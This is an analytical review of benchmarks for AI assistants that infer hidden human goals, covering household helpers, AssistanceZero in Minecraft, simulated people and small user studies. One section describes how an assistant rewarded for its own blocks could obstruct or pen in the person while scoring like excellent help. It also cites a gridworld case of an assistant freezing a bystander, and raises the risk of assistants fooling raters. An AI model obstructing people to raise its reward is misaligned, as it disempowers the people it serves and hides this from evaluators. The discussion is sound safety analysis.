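*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) makes a comparison that has the same problem. One version of its assistant asks a language model for the most likely goal. Another has the model compare goals in pairs to build a probability distribution. Comparing pairs usually takes many more calls to the model, so a better result for the second version wouldn't show that the distribution caused the improvement.

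Some of the drop from 19.1% to 10.3% may also come from the planner, whose weights suit a list of goals. NOPA's planner, which MindZero borrows for the household, sets its level of caution by the share of predicted goals that include a subgoal. If there is only one goal, every part of it has a probability of 1. In the plate example, the value rises from 15 to 55 even if the assistant has no better reason than before to expect a plate. The helper sets off immediately, and it has no reason to hand the plate to the person instead of guessing the table. A planner for a single goal could be made to wait longer or to penalize its own effort more heavily. A fair comparison would pair each belief with the best planner for it, with both tuned on the training episodes.

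Sometimes removing part of the belief has no effect because the test doesn't require that part. *COOPERA* (2025) simulates people with different personalities and habits, whom a robot helps over several days. Removing the robot's inference of personal traits significantly reduced its success in the settings with several people, because it struggled to tell them apart. In a benchmark with one simulated person, or several who behave alike, the same ablation could easily have shown no effect, and the designers might have concluded that traits don't matter.

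A more drastic ablation removes the explicit goal and trains the assistant to act directly on what it sees. Cao and colleagues did this in their household test, and the version with a separate model of the person gave better help. But *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that many assistants that reason about goals take as given the set of possible goals, the link between goals and actions, and the way the person behaves. None of the ablations of NOPA or MindZero removes the set of possible goals. Even with uniform proposals, NOPA draws from goals that the benchmark's designers wrote, and MindZero's household prompt names the possible tasks in every version. Deleting the task names from the prompt, or testing with a chore not among them, would show how much of the speedup depends on that list.

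## Helping to build houses in Minecraft

The assistants in the last section helped with a small set of chores, whereas the Minecraft benchmark tests an assistant on houses it has never seen. Laidlaw and colleagues used one method to train an assistant for this problem, tested it, and tried to find out why a more ordinary method fails.

### With and without the blueprint

The standard method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. PPO lets a neural network act, then makes an action slightly more likely if it led to more reward than the network predicted. When the trained network can see the blueprint and builds alone, it completes 79% of a house in 3 minutes and 96% in 5, while human players took 20 minutes to reach 95%.

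PPO does much worse as an assistant that cannot see the blueprint. Its first version contributed 0.0% of the house, and the simulated person needed about as many actions as when building alone.

The comparison shows that PPO can handle the three-dimensional site and the thousands of possible actions, but the missing blueprint may not be the only obstacle, because the two training runs differed in other ways. According to the published settings, the lone builder trained for 32 million steps (100 rounds of 500 steps in 640 copies of the game) and the assistant for 4.9 million. The assistant also had to share the site with another player. A closer comparison would train PPO alongside the same simulated person, for the same number of steps, with the blueprint visible. That run would also provide the oracle assistant that this benchmark lacks.

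Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the problem to noise in the reward. The assistant and the person share a reward, so the assistant's score also depends on the blocks the person places, which the assistant can influence only indirectly. The assistant is also unsure of the goal, so a sensible guess will sometimes lose a point.

The reward signal is weak. A block that is right 60% of the time earns 0.2 points on average, but each attempt earns either +1 or −1, so it takes about 100 attempts to tell that average reliably from zero. With a discount factor of 0.95, the reward credited to an action comes mostly from the next 20 steps, during which the simulated person typically places or breaks two or three blocks. Early in training, most of the assistant's own blocks are wrong, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to build nothing.

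Their second explanation is that PPO has to learn from this noisy signal both what the person wants and what to do about it. They tried several remedies, which partly test both explanations. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks removes the noise that the person's blocks add, but it raised the assistant's share of the house only from 2.2% to 3.5%. Adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block raised it to 7.2%. When they also trained the network to predict the whole house, the assistant's share fell to 2.8%.

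The last result is some evidence against the idea that PPO only lacked a good way to learn the goal. But PPO doesn't force the network to use its prediction when it chooses an action. The network still has to learn by trial and error to place stone when it predicts a stone wall.

### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero, the method the paper is named after, extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by using a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules, so it can work out the position after any move. An assistant in Minecraft can't do this, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the house the person wants, which the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore predicts both the person's actions and the reward.

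A single network, which has a memory of the episode so far, produces four outputs:

- the policy, a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- the value, an estimate of the discounted reward still to come;
- the goal prediction, which gives each of the ten block types a probability in every cell;
- a probability for each action the person might take next.

The goal prediction treats cells separately, so it cannot represent that the walls are either all stone or all wood. This limitation matters less because the edit distance is summed over cells, so the expected reward for a block depends only on the probabilities in its own cell. The network can also raise the probability of stone along the whole wall once the person has placed one stone block.

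Before each move, the assistant uses these outputs to simulate what might happen:

1. It picks one of its own actions, favouring those that the policy rates highly, that did well in earlier simulations, or that it has seldom tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the resulting state and estimates the reward by averaging over the goal prediction.
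4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not yet examined, where the network makes new predictions and estimates the value.
5. It uses the rewards and the final value to update its estimate for every action along the way.

Laidlaw and colleagues run 100 simulations per move in training and 20 in testing, and the assistant usually takes the action it tried most often in those simulations. Because 100 simulations are too few to try each of the 20,000 possible actions, the search first chooses a kind of action, such as placing a block, and then a location and a block type.

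Suppose the network predicts that an empty cell should hold stone with probability 0.7 and stay empty with probability 0.3. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the probability of stone were 0.4, placing it would lose 0.2 points on average, and the assistant would do better to wait. The search can also account for the information gained by waiting, because each simulated action by the person changes the goal prediction for later steps. Fern and colleagues' averaging rule, described earlier, leaves out the value of that information.

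In step 3, the search evaluates the person's actions using the goal prediction made after they act, because those actions are evidence about the house. For example, if the person breaks a block that had looked correct, the block was probably wrong. The assistant's own actions provide no evidence about the house, because the assistant can't see the goal. The search can therefore evaluate them using the earlier prediction, which makes the estimate less noisy.

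### What each part of the training teaches

The network learns from recorded episodes by minimising a weighted sum of five terms, averaged over the steps. In the table, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and G is the discounted reward that actually followed.

| Term | What it trains | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| D(search, policy) | the policy, to match the choices the search made | 1 |
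| (value − G)² | the value, to match the reward that followed | 0.01 |
| −log p(true house) | the goal prediction, to give the true house a high probability | 3 |
| D(new goal prediction, old goal prediction) | the goal prediction, to stay close to what it was when the episode took place | rises from 0 to 30 |
| −log p(person's actual action) | the prediction of the person's next action | 1 |

The third term gives the goal prediction a much clearer signal than the reward does, because the network learns the right answer for every cell at every step, whether or not anyone has touched that cell.

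Laidlaw and colleagues added the fourth term because the goal prediction kept overfitting to the most recent houses. The training schedule may explain why. Each round takes 64 steps from each of 256 games, and an episode can last 1,500 steps, so the network may train on the same 256 houses for more than 20 rounds in a row. In a separate test, removing the term reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25.2% to 18.1%, although the margins of error overlap.

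The same test included a version without memory, whose share was −0.6%. The drop is striking because even this version could observe which player had last changed each cell, though not the order of the changes or where the person had been walking. PPO did slightly better without memory, which suggests that it never learned to use its memory.

### Results on unseen houses

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant in 1,000 episodes on houses from the test set. The simulated person was a network trained to imitate human players.

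| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the person takes 21% fewer actions and more of the house gets built. If the two players' shares add up to the total, the person's share of the house falls from 70.8% to 52.8%. So about two thirds of what the assistant built replaced the person's work, and the other third would otherwise have been left unbuilt.

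The last row shows that AssistanceZero helps just as much without search, when it picks actions straight from the policy as PPO does. Computing for longer before each move therefore can't be the only reason it beats PPO. Search seems to have helped during training, by giving the policy good choices to copy.

AssistanceZero trained for 8.2 million steps, against 4.9 million for the PPO assistant, and ran 100 simulations at each step. A comparison with equal training compute would show how much of the advantage comes from the method itself, though PPO made so little progress that more training might not have helped.

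The small differences between PPO versions are less reliable than the gap between PPO and AssistanceZero. For the version that rewards the assistant only for its own blocks, the share is 3.5% in the main results but 0.0% in an appendix, under what appear to be the same settings. If these figures come from two training runs, chance variation between runs matters about as much as some of the changes being compared, though it could hardly explain a gap of 20 percentage points.

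### Rewarding the assistant's own blocks

The best PPO version's result depends partly on a reward that no longer fits the assistance game. Under the shared reward, PPO's assistant either walked about or kept placing and breaking the same block, for a net reward of zero. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore rewarded it only for its own blocks. This is why they warned, as mentioned earlier, that such an assistant might learn to keep the person from acting.

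Suppose ten blocks are missing and each player would place five of them. Without discounting, the shared reward is 10 points no matter who places the blocks. An assistant rewarded only for its own blocks would get 5 points if it let the person build, and 10 if it kept the person from building and placed every block itself.

The assistant could keep the person away without losing many points. It might wall them in with blocks that don't belong to the house, losing a point for each block but regaining it when it removes the block later. It could also gain from the person's mistakes, because this assistant loses nothing when the person places a wrong block and earns a point for removing it.

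There is no sign that any PPO version learned to do this. The worry is more serious for a capable assistant, because the problem would not show up in the benchmark's scores. If an assistant predicted the house well and kept the person penned in, the completion rate would be high, the person's action count low and the assistant's share large, just as with excellent help. An evaluator could tell the two apart by counting how often the assistant blocks the person's way, or by watching a sample of episodes.

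*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* shows in a gridworld experiment that training can produce this sort of obstruction. An assistant that could freeze a bystander was trained to help a user by inferring the user's goal, and it froze the bystander whenever they tried to move while the user was nearby. The bystander was not the person receiving help, and the reward was different, but the assistant still learned to obstruct because doing so increased its reward.

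Sharing the reward removes most of the assistant's incentive to exclude the person, but perhaps not all of it. If a clumsy builder places more wrong blocks than right ones, the shared reward falls, so the assistant could still gain by obstructing them.

### Against an assistant that imitates a helper

In a second comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues used a more capable simulated person, which combines imitation with planning, and retrained AssistanceZero to work with it. They compared the retrained assistant with two others modelled on how companies build language-model assistants.

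The first assistant resembles code autocompletion. It is a network trained to predict a builder's actions from recordings of 10,000 episodes in which a simulated person built houses, with the blueprints removed. It mostly builds when it is confident about what the person would do next. The second assistant is the same network, trained further on recordings of an experienced Minecraft player helping other people. This step corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate answers written by people.

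| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocompletion | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saves the person 66 actions, or 27%, while the imitator saves 4, which is within the margin of error. The improvement in completion is less certain, because the ranges overlap: 92.6 ± 2.4 with AssistanceZero and 90.0 ± 0.8 for the person alone. AssistanceZero's margins are at least about three times as wide as the others. That would make sense if its row came from roughly 100 episodes, but Laidlaw and colleagues give 1,000 for every assistant.

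The imitator learned from only nine recorded episodes of a human helper, and searching through 540 combinations of training settings could not add to that data. AssistanceZero trained with a simulated person for the equivalent of more than 5,000 full-length episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues built that simulated person from the same nine episodes and nine more of people building alone. One reading of the result is that a few recordings are more useful for simulating a person to train with than as examples of help to copy. Whether this would hold with thousands of recorded helpers is an open question.

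AssistanceZero also had the advantage of being tested with the same simulated person it had trained with, so its predictions of the person's next action were fitted to that person's behaviour, including their particular mistakes. The imitator had instead learned from real people and a different simulated person.

### The missing comparison with RLHF

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare an assistant's responses and the assistant learns to produce the ones they prefer. Their experiments include the imitation stage that usually comes before RLHF, but not RLHF itself.

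One reason they give is that researchers usually formulate RLHF for one agent acting alone, whereas here a second player is always active. Another is that people compare single responses from language models, so in Minecraft they would have to compare single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater could hardly say whether stepping left was more helpful than going up. They also say that language models with only supervised fine-tuning often perform nearly as well as those with RLHF.

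The last reason is weaker here because the fine-tuned assistant built only 2.9% of the house, so there might have been a lot for feedback to improve. The problem with single actions also seems avoidable, since raters could watch two half-minute clips and pick the one with the better help.

Without such a baseline, the results don't test the earlier argument that people's approval can reward an assistant for only seeming helpful. This benchmark would suit that test well. An evaluator could train one assistant on raters' preferences and another on the blueprint score, then check whether the assistant trained on preferences earned high ratings while building the wrong things. Whether the raters could see the blueprint would matter, since someone who doesn't know the goal is easier to fool.

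### Which blocks require knowing the goal

AssistanceZero's share of 26% or 27% counts every correct action equally, even those that took little knowledge of the house. In one video that Laidlaw and colleagues have published, the person outlines a foundation and the assistant digs out the ground inside it. In another, the assistant continues a roof after the person has started it and moved on to something else. What belongs inside a finished outline is easy to guess. A roof takes more inference because its slope and material vary, and a decoration may appear in only one house. An assistant that did most of the digging and left the decorations to the person could still earn a respectable score.

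The evaluation lacks a control assistant that helps without inferring the particular house. One such control would keep AssistanceZero's planner but freeze its goal prediction at the start of the episode, so that it built only what most houses have in common. Another could make minimal use of the person's work as evidence by following a simple rule, such as digging wherever the person has closed an outline. If AssistanceZero did little better than these two, most of its help would come from routine work.

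An evaluator could also sort the assistant's correct blocks by how predictable they were. Before the person acts, the network gives every cell a probability for its correct block type. Getting a cell right takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits of information about this house if that probability is 0.9, and 4.3 bits if it is 0.05. Reporting the share separately for predictable and surprising cells would show whether the assistant had learned anything specific from the person, and would need no new training runs.

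The upper end of the scale also needs a control. A rough estimate can assume that PPO works as fast as it does with the blueprint visible, and that it and the more capable simulated person don't get in each other's way. In three minutes, PPO builds 79% of a house and the person builds 26%, so together they would finish in slightly less time, with PPO building about three quarters of the house. By this estimate, AssistanceZero provides around a third of the help that an assistant with the blueprint could give. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap an assistant without the blueprint could close.

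Other researchers could run all these controls, because the software package *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* includes the code for every experiment in the paper. But nobody seems to have published a competing result on the benchmark, and later work on assistance games has mostly addressed other problems. For example, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* extends the framework to goals that people express in conversation and may change as they talk.

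The most direct successor is BlockAssist, a demonstration that the computing company Gensyn describes in *Introducing BlockAssist*. It uses the AssistanceZero setup but lets ordinary players train their own assistants. An assistant starts with little more than the game's commands, and after each episode the recording of the player's actions helps to train an updated version. Gensyn claims that every block a player places makes the assistant smarter, but its announcement includes no measurements of how much the assistant helps.

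## Checking the simulated person against real participants

Nearly every result so far comes from a simulated person, a program that lets an evaluator run thousands of episodes. The scores apply to real people only if the program behaves enough like them. Researchers check this by comparing the program's actions with recordings of people. They also test the finished assistant with participants to whom the experimenter assigns a goal.

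### Ways to build a simulated person

| Type | How it chooses actions | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | always heads straight for the goal | Du and colleagues' gridworld |
| Planner | searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal | Puig and colleagues' apartments |
| Noisily optimal policy | usually takes the best action, sometimes a worse one | Zhang and colleagues' gridworld |
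| Imitation | copies what people did in similar situations | Minecraft |
| Imitation with planning | looks for good actions among those people tend to take | Minecraft |

A noisily optimal policy makes better actions more likely without ruling out the others:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(Q(s, a, g) / τ).

Here Q is the reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s with goal g, and τ, the temperature, sets how often the person chooses badly. If each wasted step reduces the reward by 1, an action that wastes one step is exp(−1/τ) times as likely as the best action, or 37% as likely when τ = 1. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.01 in their gridworld, which makes such an action practically impossible. To produce some mistakes, they have the person act at random 15% of the time during the tests.

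People's mistakes tend to follow a pattern, such as looking for their glasses in the same wrong cupboard every time. Such mistakes can mislead an assistant for much longer than random ones, which it can average out fairly easily.

Imitation can capture such patterns without a theory of why people act as they do, but it needs recordings. Its errors also compound, because a small mistake takes the program into a situation the recordings don't cover, where its next action is even less reliable. Adding a planner helps it recover.

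### Eight models of a Minecraft builder

Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated people and compared them with real ones, using the 18 recordings mentioned earlier. In nine of these, a person builds alone, and in the other nine, a person builds with an experienced helper who can't see the blueprint. The recordings come from five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before.

Two of the eight models use no recordings and learn only to maximise the reward. One uses PPO, with settings that make it a noisily optimal policy, and the other uses AlphaZero. Three more models imitate the recordings. One was trained on people building alone, one on people building with a helper, and one on all 18 episodes. Each of the last three adds planning to one of these imitation models using piKL, which runs a tree search for rewarding actions but favours those to which the imitation network assigns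 high probability.

To measure how well a model predicts people, they use

cross-entropy = −average of log πH(a | s, θ),

where a is the action that the person really took. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a value of 1.89 means that the model gave the real action a probability of e^(−1.89), or about 15%, as a geometric average.

| Simulated person | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with a helper | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
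|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, building alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, with a helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| With planning, building alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| With planning, with a helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| With planning, all recordings | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
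| Real participants | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models predict people very badly. AlphaZero's cross-entropy of 6.85 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,000 for the person's actual action, and PPO's 12.23 to about 1 in 200,000. The models could still be right at many steps, because cross-entropy penalises overconfident errors severely. A model that gave the actual action a probability of 90% in four cases out of five, and 10^(−20) in the fifth, would score 9.3. But an assistant trained with such a simulated person would learn to treat an ordinary human detour as almost impossible.

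Counting correct predictions avoids this problem, and it also favours imitation. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, recorded 190 people who each played 30 games in a gridworld with an AI partner. A model that assumed people take the shortest path to their goal predicted 45% of their actions, while an imitation network predicted 79%. Part of the gap may arise because two routes are often equally short, so a model that picks one can be wrong about a person who takes the other.

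In Minecraft, the imitation models predict people's actions well but build too slowly, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to compounding errors. With planning, the simulated person predicts people's actions slightly less well but builds at about the human pace. Pace matters because even a good assistant can contribute little if the person finishes most of the house in three minutes.

The match in pace is partly the result of tuning. One setting of piKL controls how strongly the search follows the imitation network. In five minutes, the simulated person builds 60% of the house at a setting of 10, 44% at 30 (the value in the table), and 36% at 50. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30 partly because it came close to their participants' pace, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that the model is realistic. A better test would use recordings of people whose data weren't used in the tuning.

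Five people are also a small basis for a model of people in general. With so few recordings, the imitation network relied on extra training examples made by shuffling the block types. When Laidlaw and colleagues left these out, the network's cross-entropy on people building alone rose from 1.89 to 2.41. When they instead removed the network's memory of earlier steps, it rose to 2.13. They suggest that memory lets one network represent people of different skill by detecting early in an episode how good the builder is. Their simplified definition of the person's policy, described earlier, doesn't allow for such memory.

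Yu and colleagues tested for differences between people more directly by training their imitation network on 152 people and evaluating it on 19 others. In a later experiment with new participants and different AI partners, its accuracy fell only to 73%.

#### Swapping the simulated people

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether assistants had learned only the habits of the person they trained with. They trained an assistant with each of the eight simulated people and tested it with all eight, for 100 episodes per pair. Most assistants still reduced the person's work without lowering the share of the house that got built. Assistants trained with an imitation-and-planning person did best, and those trained with a PPO or AlphaZero person did worst.

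This comparison favours the models based on recordings, because six of the eight test partners derive from the same 18 episodes. An assistant trained with an imitator is therefore tested mostly with partners built from the same data as its training partner, an advantage that an assistant trained with a PPO partner lacks. Testing several of these assistants with real participants would be more convincing, but the study with people included only the one trained with the best simulated person.

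### One planner in two roles

A misleading match can come from a shared planner as well as from recordings. In Puig and colleagues' household tests, the same planner drives the simulated person and makes the predictions that their assistant, NOPA, checks against that person's actions.

This check is demanding with a real person, who may fetch the forks before the plates for no particular reason. It is much easier to pass when the simulated person and the prediction come from the same program. The two copies may behave differently, since the planner has settings for how much it searches, but they use the same criteria for a sensible way to set a table.

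An invented example shows how much this can make the inference look better than it is. The person is equally likely to want to reach A or B, and the assistant assumes that they step towards their goal 95% of the time. If the assistant sees two steps towards A and one towards B, two opposite steps cancel out, and it assigns a 95% probability to A being the goal.

If the simulated person steps the right way 95% of the time, at least two of the three steps go the wrong way in only 0.7% of episodes. With a real person who steps the right way 75% of the time, this happens in 16% of episodes. After any such sequence, the assistant is at least 95% sure of the wrong goal. An assistant with an accurate model of this person would be only 75% sure after two steps one way and one the other, and might sensibly wait.

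The error also affects ablations. Removing NOPA's check against the person's actions made its help significantly worse, but in those tests the check used the right planner. With people, the check might help less or even do harm, and nobody tested NOPA without the check with participants.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in the household, where a language model judges the proposed goals during training. In their gridworld, one shortest-path planner judges the goals and another controls the simulated person. Their study with real participants covers only the household, so nobody has checked the gridworld speedups with people.

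An evaluator can reduce the problem by also running the test with a simulated person controlled by a different planner from the assistant's, or by an imitation model, and reporting both results. If the assistant's speedup is much smaller in the second test, it depends on a match between the person's planning and the assistant's that won't exist with real users.

### People who know that the assistant is watching

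A person who knows an assistant is trying to work out their goal may act partly to inform it. They might place the first block of each wall early to show the outline, or break one wrong block and wait to see if the assistant removes the rest. Participants in the Minecraft study had a reason to do this because the instructions told them the assistant couldn't see the blueprint.

The recordings allow a rough check for such behaviour. On the episodes with a helper, an imitation model trained on that kind of episode has a cross-entropy of 2.06, compared with 2.15 for a model trained on people building alone, so the first model assigns about 9% more probability to the real actions. People may act slightly differently when someone is helping, but there are only nine episodes of each kind, and the difference could also arise because a helper changes what is left to build. A cleaner experiment would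 keep the assistant the same and vary only whether participants believe it knows the goal.

There is better evidence that people adapt to what they think an AI is doing. Yu and colleagues used a game in which a person and an AI can each reach two places, marked with a star and a triangle. They earn points only if both reach the same symbol, and they can't communicate, so each has to guess where the other is going. The players have to settle on a goal during the game, so it isn't a hidden-goal benchmark, but it shows what happens when a simulated person doesn't make these guesses.

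The researchers trained one AI to play with a copy of itself, which assumes that people act optimally. They trained a second with a simulated person that imitates people but ignores what the AI seems to intend, and a third with a simulated person that tries to infer the AI's goal. The table shows the team's score with each type of simulated person.

| Simulated person in the test | AI trained with itself | AI trained with imitation | AI trained with a person who infers its goal |
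|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.625 | 0.525 | 0.618 |
| Imitation | 0.490 | 0.633 | 0.576 |
| Infers the AI's goal | 0.641 | 0.657 | 0.768 |

In every row, the best AI is the one trained with that row's type of person, so an evaluator who used only one simulated person would have determined the winner by choosing that person. To find out which AI worked best with real people, Yu and colleagues divided 400 participants among these three AIs and two others. The AI that expected people to infer its goal did best (p < 0.0001 against the one trained with imitation), and the AI trained with itself did significantly worse than all the others.

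The same could happen with a person who acts to inform the assistant. In the block-building example, treating a block at the side as a signal helped if the person meant it as one and did harm if not. A benchmark whose simulated person never signals would favour an assistant that expects no signals, even if real users would be better off with one that expects them.

### Three studies with assigned goals

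Three studies have tested the assistants from the household and Minecraft benchmarks with real participants.

| | Household, 2023 | Household, 2026 | Minecraft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Puig and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
| Participants | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Assigned goals | 10 household tasks | 4 household tasks | a different house for each participant |
| Conditions | alone, random goal, likeliest goal, NOPA | alone, untrained model, MindZero, Gemini-3-Flash | alone, imitation, AssistanceZero, human expert |
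| Main measures | speedup | speedup | blocks handled, ratings |

The 2023 household study consisted of 40 trials, one for each combination of task and condition. Participants had never used the system and didn't know which helper they were working with. The three helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated person, with NOPA first. Puig and colleagues found no significant difference between NOPA's speedup with people and its speedup with the simulated person on the same tasks (p = 0.40).

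The three helpers ranked in the same order with real participants as with the simulated person. This is weak evidence that the simulated person is realistic, because there are only six possible orders and one of the helpers pursued a random goal. The speedups also don't isolate the helper's effect. If different people did a task alone and with the helper, the speedup includes the difference in their skill. If the same person did both, they already knew where things were the second time.

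In the 2026 study, participants replaced the simulated person in four of the household test tasks. Every condition used the same planner for the helper and differed only in the model that inferred the goal.

| Model inferring the goal | Speedup with simulated person | Speedup with participants |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with MindZero | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | 23.4% |

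MindZero's advantage over its untrained base model also holds with real participants. Its 19.7% has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, which puts it about three standard errors above no help. Its close agreement with the simulated figure is partly luck, since the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 34%. Of the two leading models, MindZero does slightly better with the simulated person and Gemini-3-Flash does slightly better with real participants, but neither difference is large enough to be sure of.

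The Minecraft study compared assistants within each participant. Everyone built their house five times, once for practice and then once in each of the four conditions. People build faster once they know a house, so Laidlaw and colleagues varied the order of the conditions using a Latin square, in which each condition comes first, second, third and last equally often. They told participants nothing about the three assistants, including whether they differed.

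On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 ± 0.4, the imitation assistant's at 1.7 ± 0.3 and the human expert's at 4.0 ± 0.5 (90% intervals). In their comments, participants were impressed that AssistanceZero could learn from a correction, and described the imitation assistant as no help at all. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. This was a one-sided test for a reduction at the 5% level, which is equivalent to a 10% threshold in a two-sided test.

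The human expert is a useful reference because, like the assistants, the expert couldn't see the blueprint. The expert's lead therefore shows that better help was possible from the same evidence, whereas an oracle assistant's lead might come entirely from knowing the goal. The ratings alone don't show precisely how large the expert's lead over AssistanceZero is, because AssistanceZero's interval ends at 3.5, where the expert's begins. Each participant rated both, so the average difference within participants, with its own interval, would be a better measure of the lead.

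### What a non-significant difference leaves open

Both household studies report a non-significant difference, which doesn't show that there is no difference. The data would not be very surprising if the true difference were zero, but in a small sample they may also be unsurprising if it were large.

Puig and colleagues compared NOPA's help to people with its help to the simulated person and report t(9) = 0.87, so the average difference over ten pairs was 0.87 times its standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors to either side, which is 2.6 times the observed difference. The true difference could therefore plausibly be up to 3.6 times as large as the observed one, or up to 1.6 times as large in the opposite direction.

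A study of this size would also miss many real differences. With ten pairs, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about as large as the standard deviation of the paired differences. Detecting a difference half as large with the same reliability takes about 34 pairs.

Gemini-3-Flash's speedup was 3.7 percentage points higher than MindZero's (p = 0.24). If the test paired each of the 12 participants' results under the two models, the standard error of the difference was about 3.0 points, and the 95% interval runs from MindZero being 3 points better to Gemini-3-Flash being 10 points better. A 10-point advantage would be half of MindZero's entire speedup, though Zhang and colleagues call the two models' performance comparable.

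To show that two assistants are about equally good, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. They can then claim equivalence if the whole interval for the difference, usually a 90% interval, lies within that margin. For a margin of 5 points, the interval here would have to lie between −5 and +5, but it runs from about −2 to +9, so the study shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

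### A simulated shopper

Checking a simulated person is harder when they talk. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can work out through conversation which task a user wants. In the shopping version, the hidden goal is one of 15 similar products. The simulated user is a language model with access to the full product description. To keep the user from revealing everything at once, a second language model keeps a record of what the user has in mind and makes it more specific as the conversation goes on.

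The researchers finished this simulator before testing it against people, so they couldn't have tuned it to match these participants. Each participant named a product they had already bought on Amazon, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and then chatted with one of three assistants. The researchers assigned 25 people to each assistant. They then ran conversations between the same assistants and simulated users who wanted the same products.

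| Assistant | Right product, real users | Right product, simulated users | Reward, real users | Reward, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 36.5% | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.5% | 47.8% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29% | 42% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Average | 40.9% | 42.0% | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The two percentages for Qwen3.5-9B follow from the averages. The reward is 1.5 times the right product's normalised rank (1 for first place, 0 for last), minus 0.02 for each turn of the conversation.

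The averages for simulated users and real participants agree because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5.4 finds the right product more often with people than with simulated users, while Qwen3.5-9B does so less often. GPT-5.4 ranks first of the three models with people but last with simulated users. Dai and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the averages that the simulated users behave much like real ones.

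With so few conversations, the percentages are uncertain, and chance could explain each of these differences. The reward is measured more precisely, and GPT-5.4's is 0.17 higher with people than with the simulator, about 2.7 times the standard error of that difference. A simulator can therefore match people on average and still misidentify the best assistant, which benchmarks are usually meant to find.

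Dai and colleagues also tested a simpler simulator that didn't make the user's request more specific over time. All three assistants earned higher rewards with it, between 1.17 and 1.22, which the researchers take as a sign that this simulated user revealed too much. The full simulator is clearly closer to the real participants for the two Qwen models. For GPT-5.4, the simpler one is closer on reward, at 1.22 compared with 1.15 for real participants, although its conversations are too short.

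The study with people also covers only the easiest kind of request. Someone who has already bought a product can describe it, but the benchmark's hardest conversations start with a request as vague as wanting a gift to keep a child busy. The paper's main shopping result comes from those conversations, in which 14 models find the right product only 22% of the time on average. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check the simulator in those conversations, because a participant who can tell the evaluator the right answer in advance no longer has a vague request.

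## People whose goals nobody specified

The shoppers in the last study could check an assistant's answer because they had already bought the product. Many people who ask for help have not yet decided what they want, but every score in a hidden-goal benchmark depends on a goal that someone has settled. These benchmarks make six assumptions about that goal, and all six have exceptions in ordinary life.

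| The design assumes that the goal | Everyday exception | Number that loses its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| exists before the help starts | a cook decides what to make after looking in the fridge | F1 score early in the task |
| is complete | a builder wants a porch but has no view on the type of wood | goal completion |
| stays fixed | two more guests announce themselves while someone is setting the table | speedup |
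| lies in the goal set | someone packs the wine glasses because they are moving house | probability given to the true goal |
| is known to the person | someone looking for a present will recognise it only on seeing it | gap to the oracle |
| covers everything the person cares about | a parent building with a child wants the child to place most of the blocks | the person's action count |

An evaluator could still calculate most of these numbers, but they would no longer measure help. If the cook has not chosen a dish, an assistant that predicts salmon at step 2 is neither right nor wrong. The prediction will look impressive if the cook settles on salmon at step 40, even if the cook chose it only because the assistant had put it on the counter.

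The speedup fails in a different way, because it compares a person's time alone with their time with the assistant, and both times must be for the same task. Suppose a person alone would take 100 steps to set the table for three and 150 to set it for five. Halfway through setting it for three, the guests call and the goal changes to five. With the assistant, the whole job takes 80 steps. The speedup is 0.25 if the evaluator uses the original goal and 0.875 if they use the new one.

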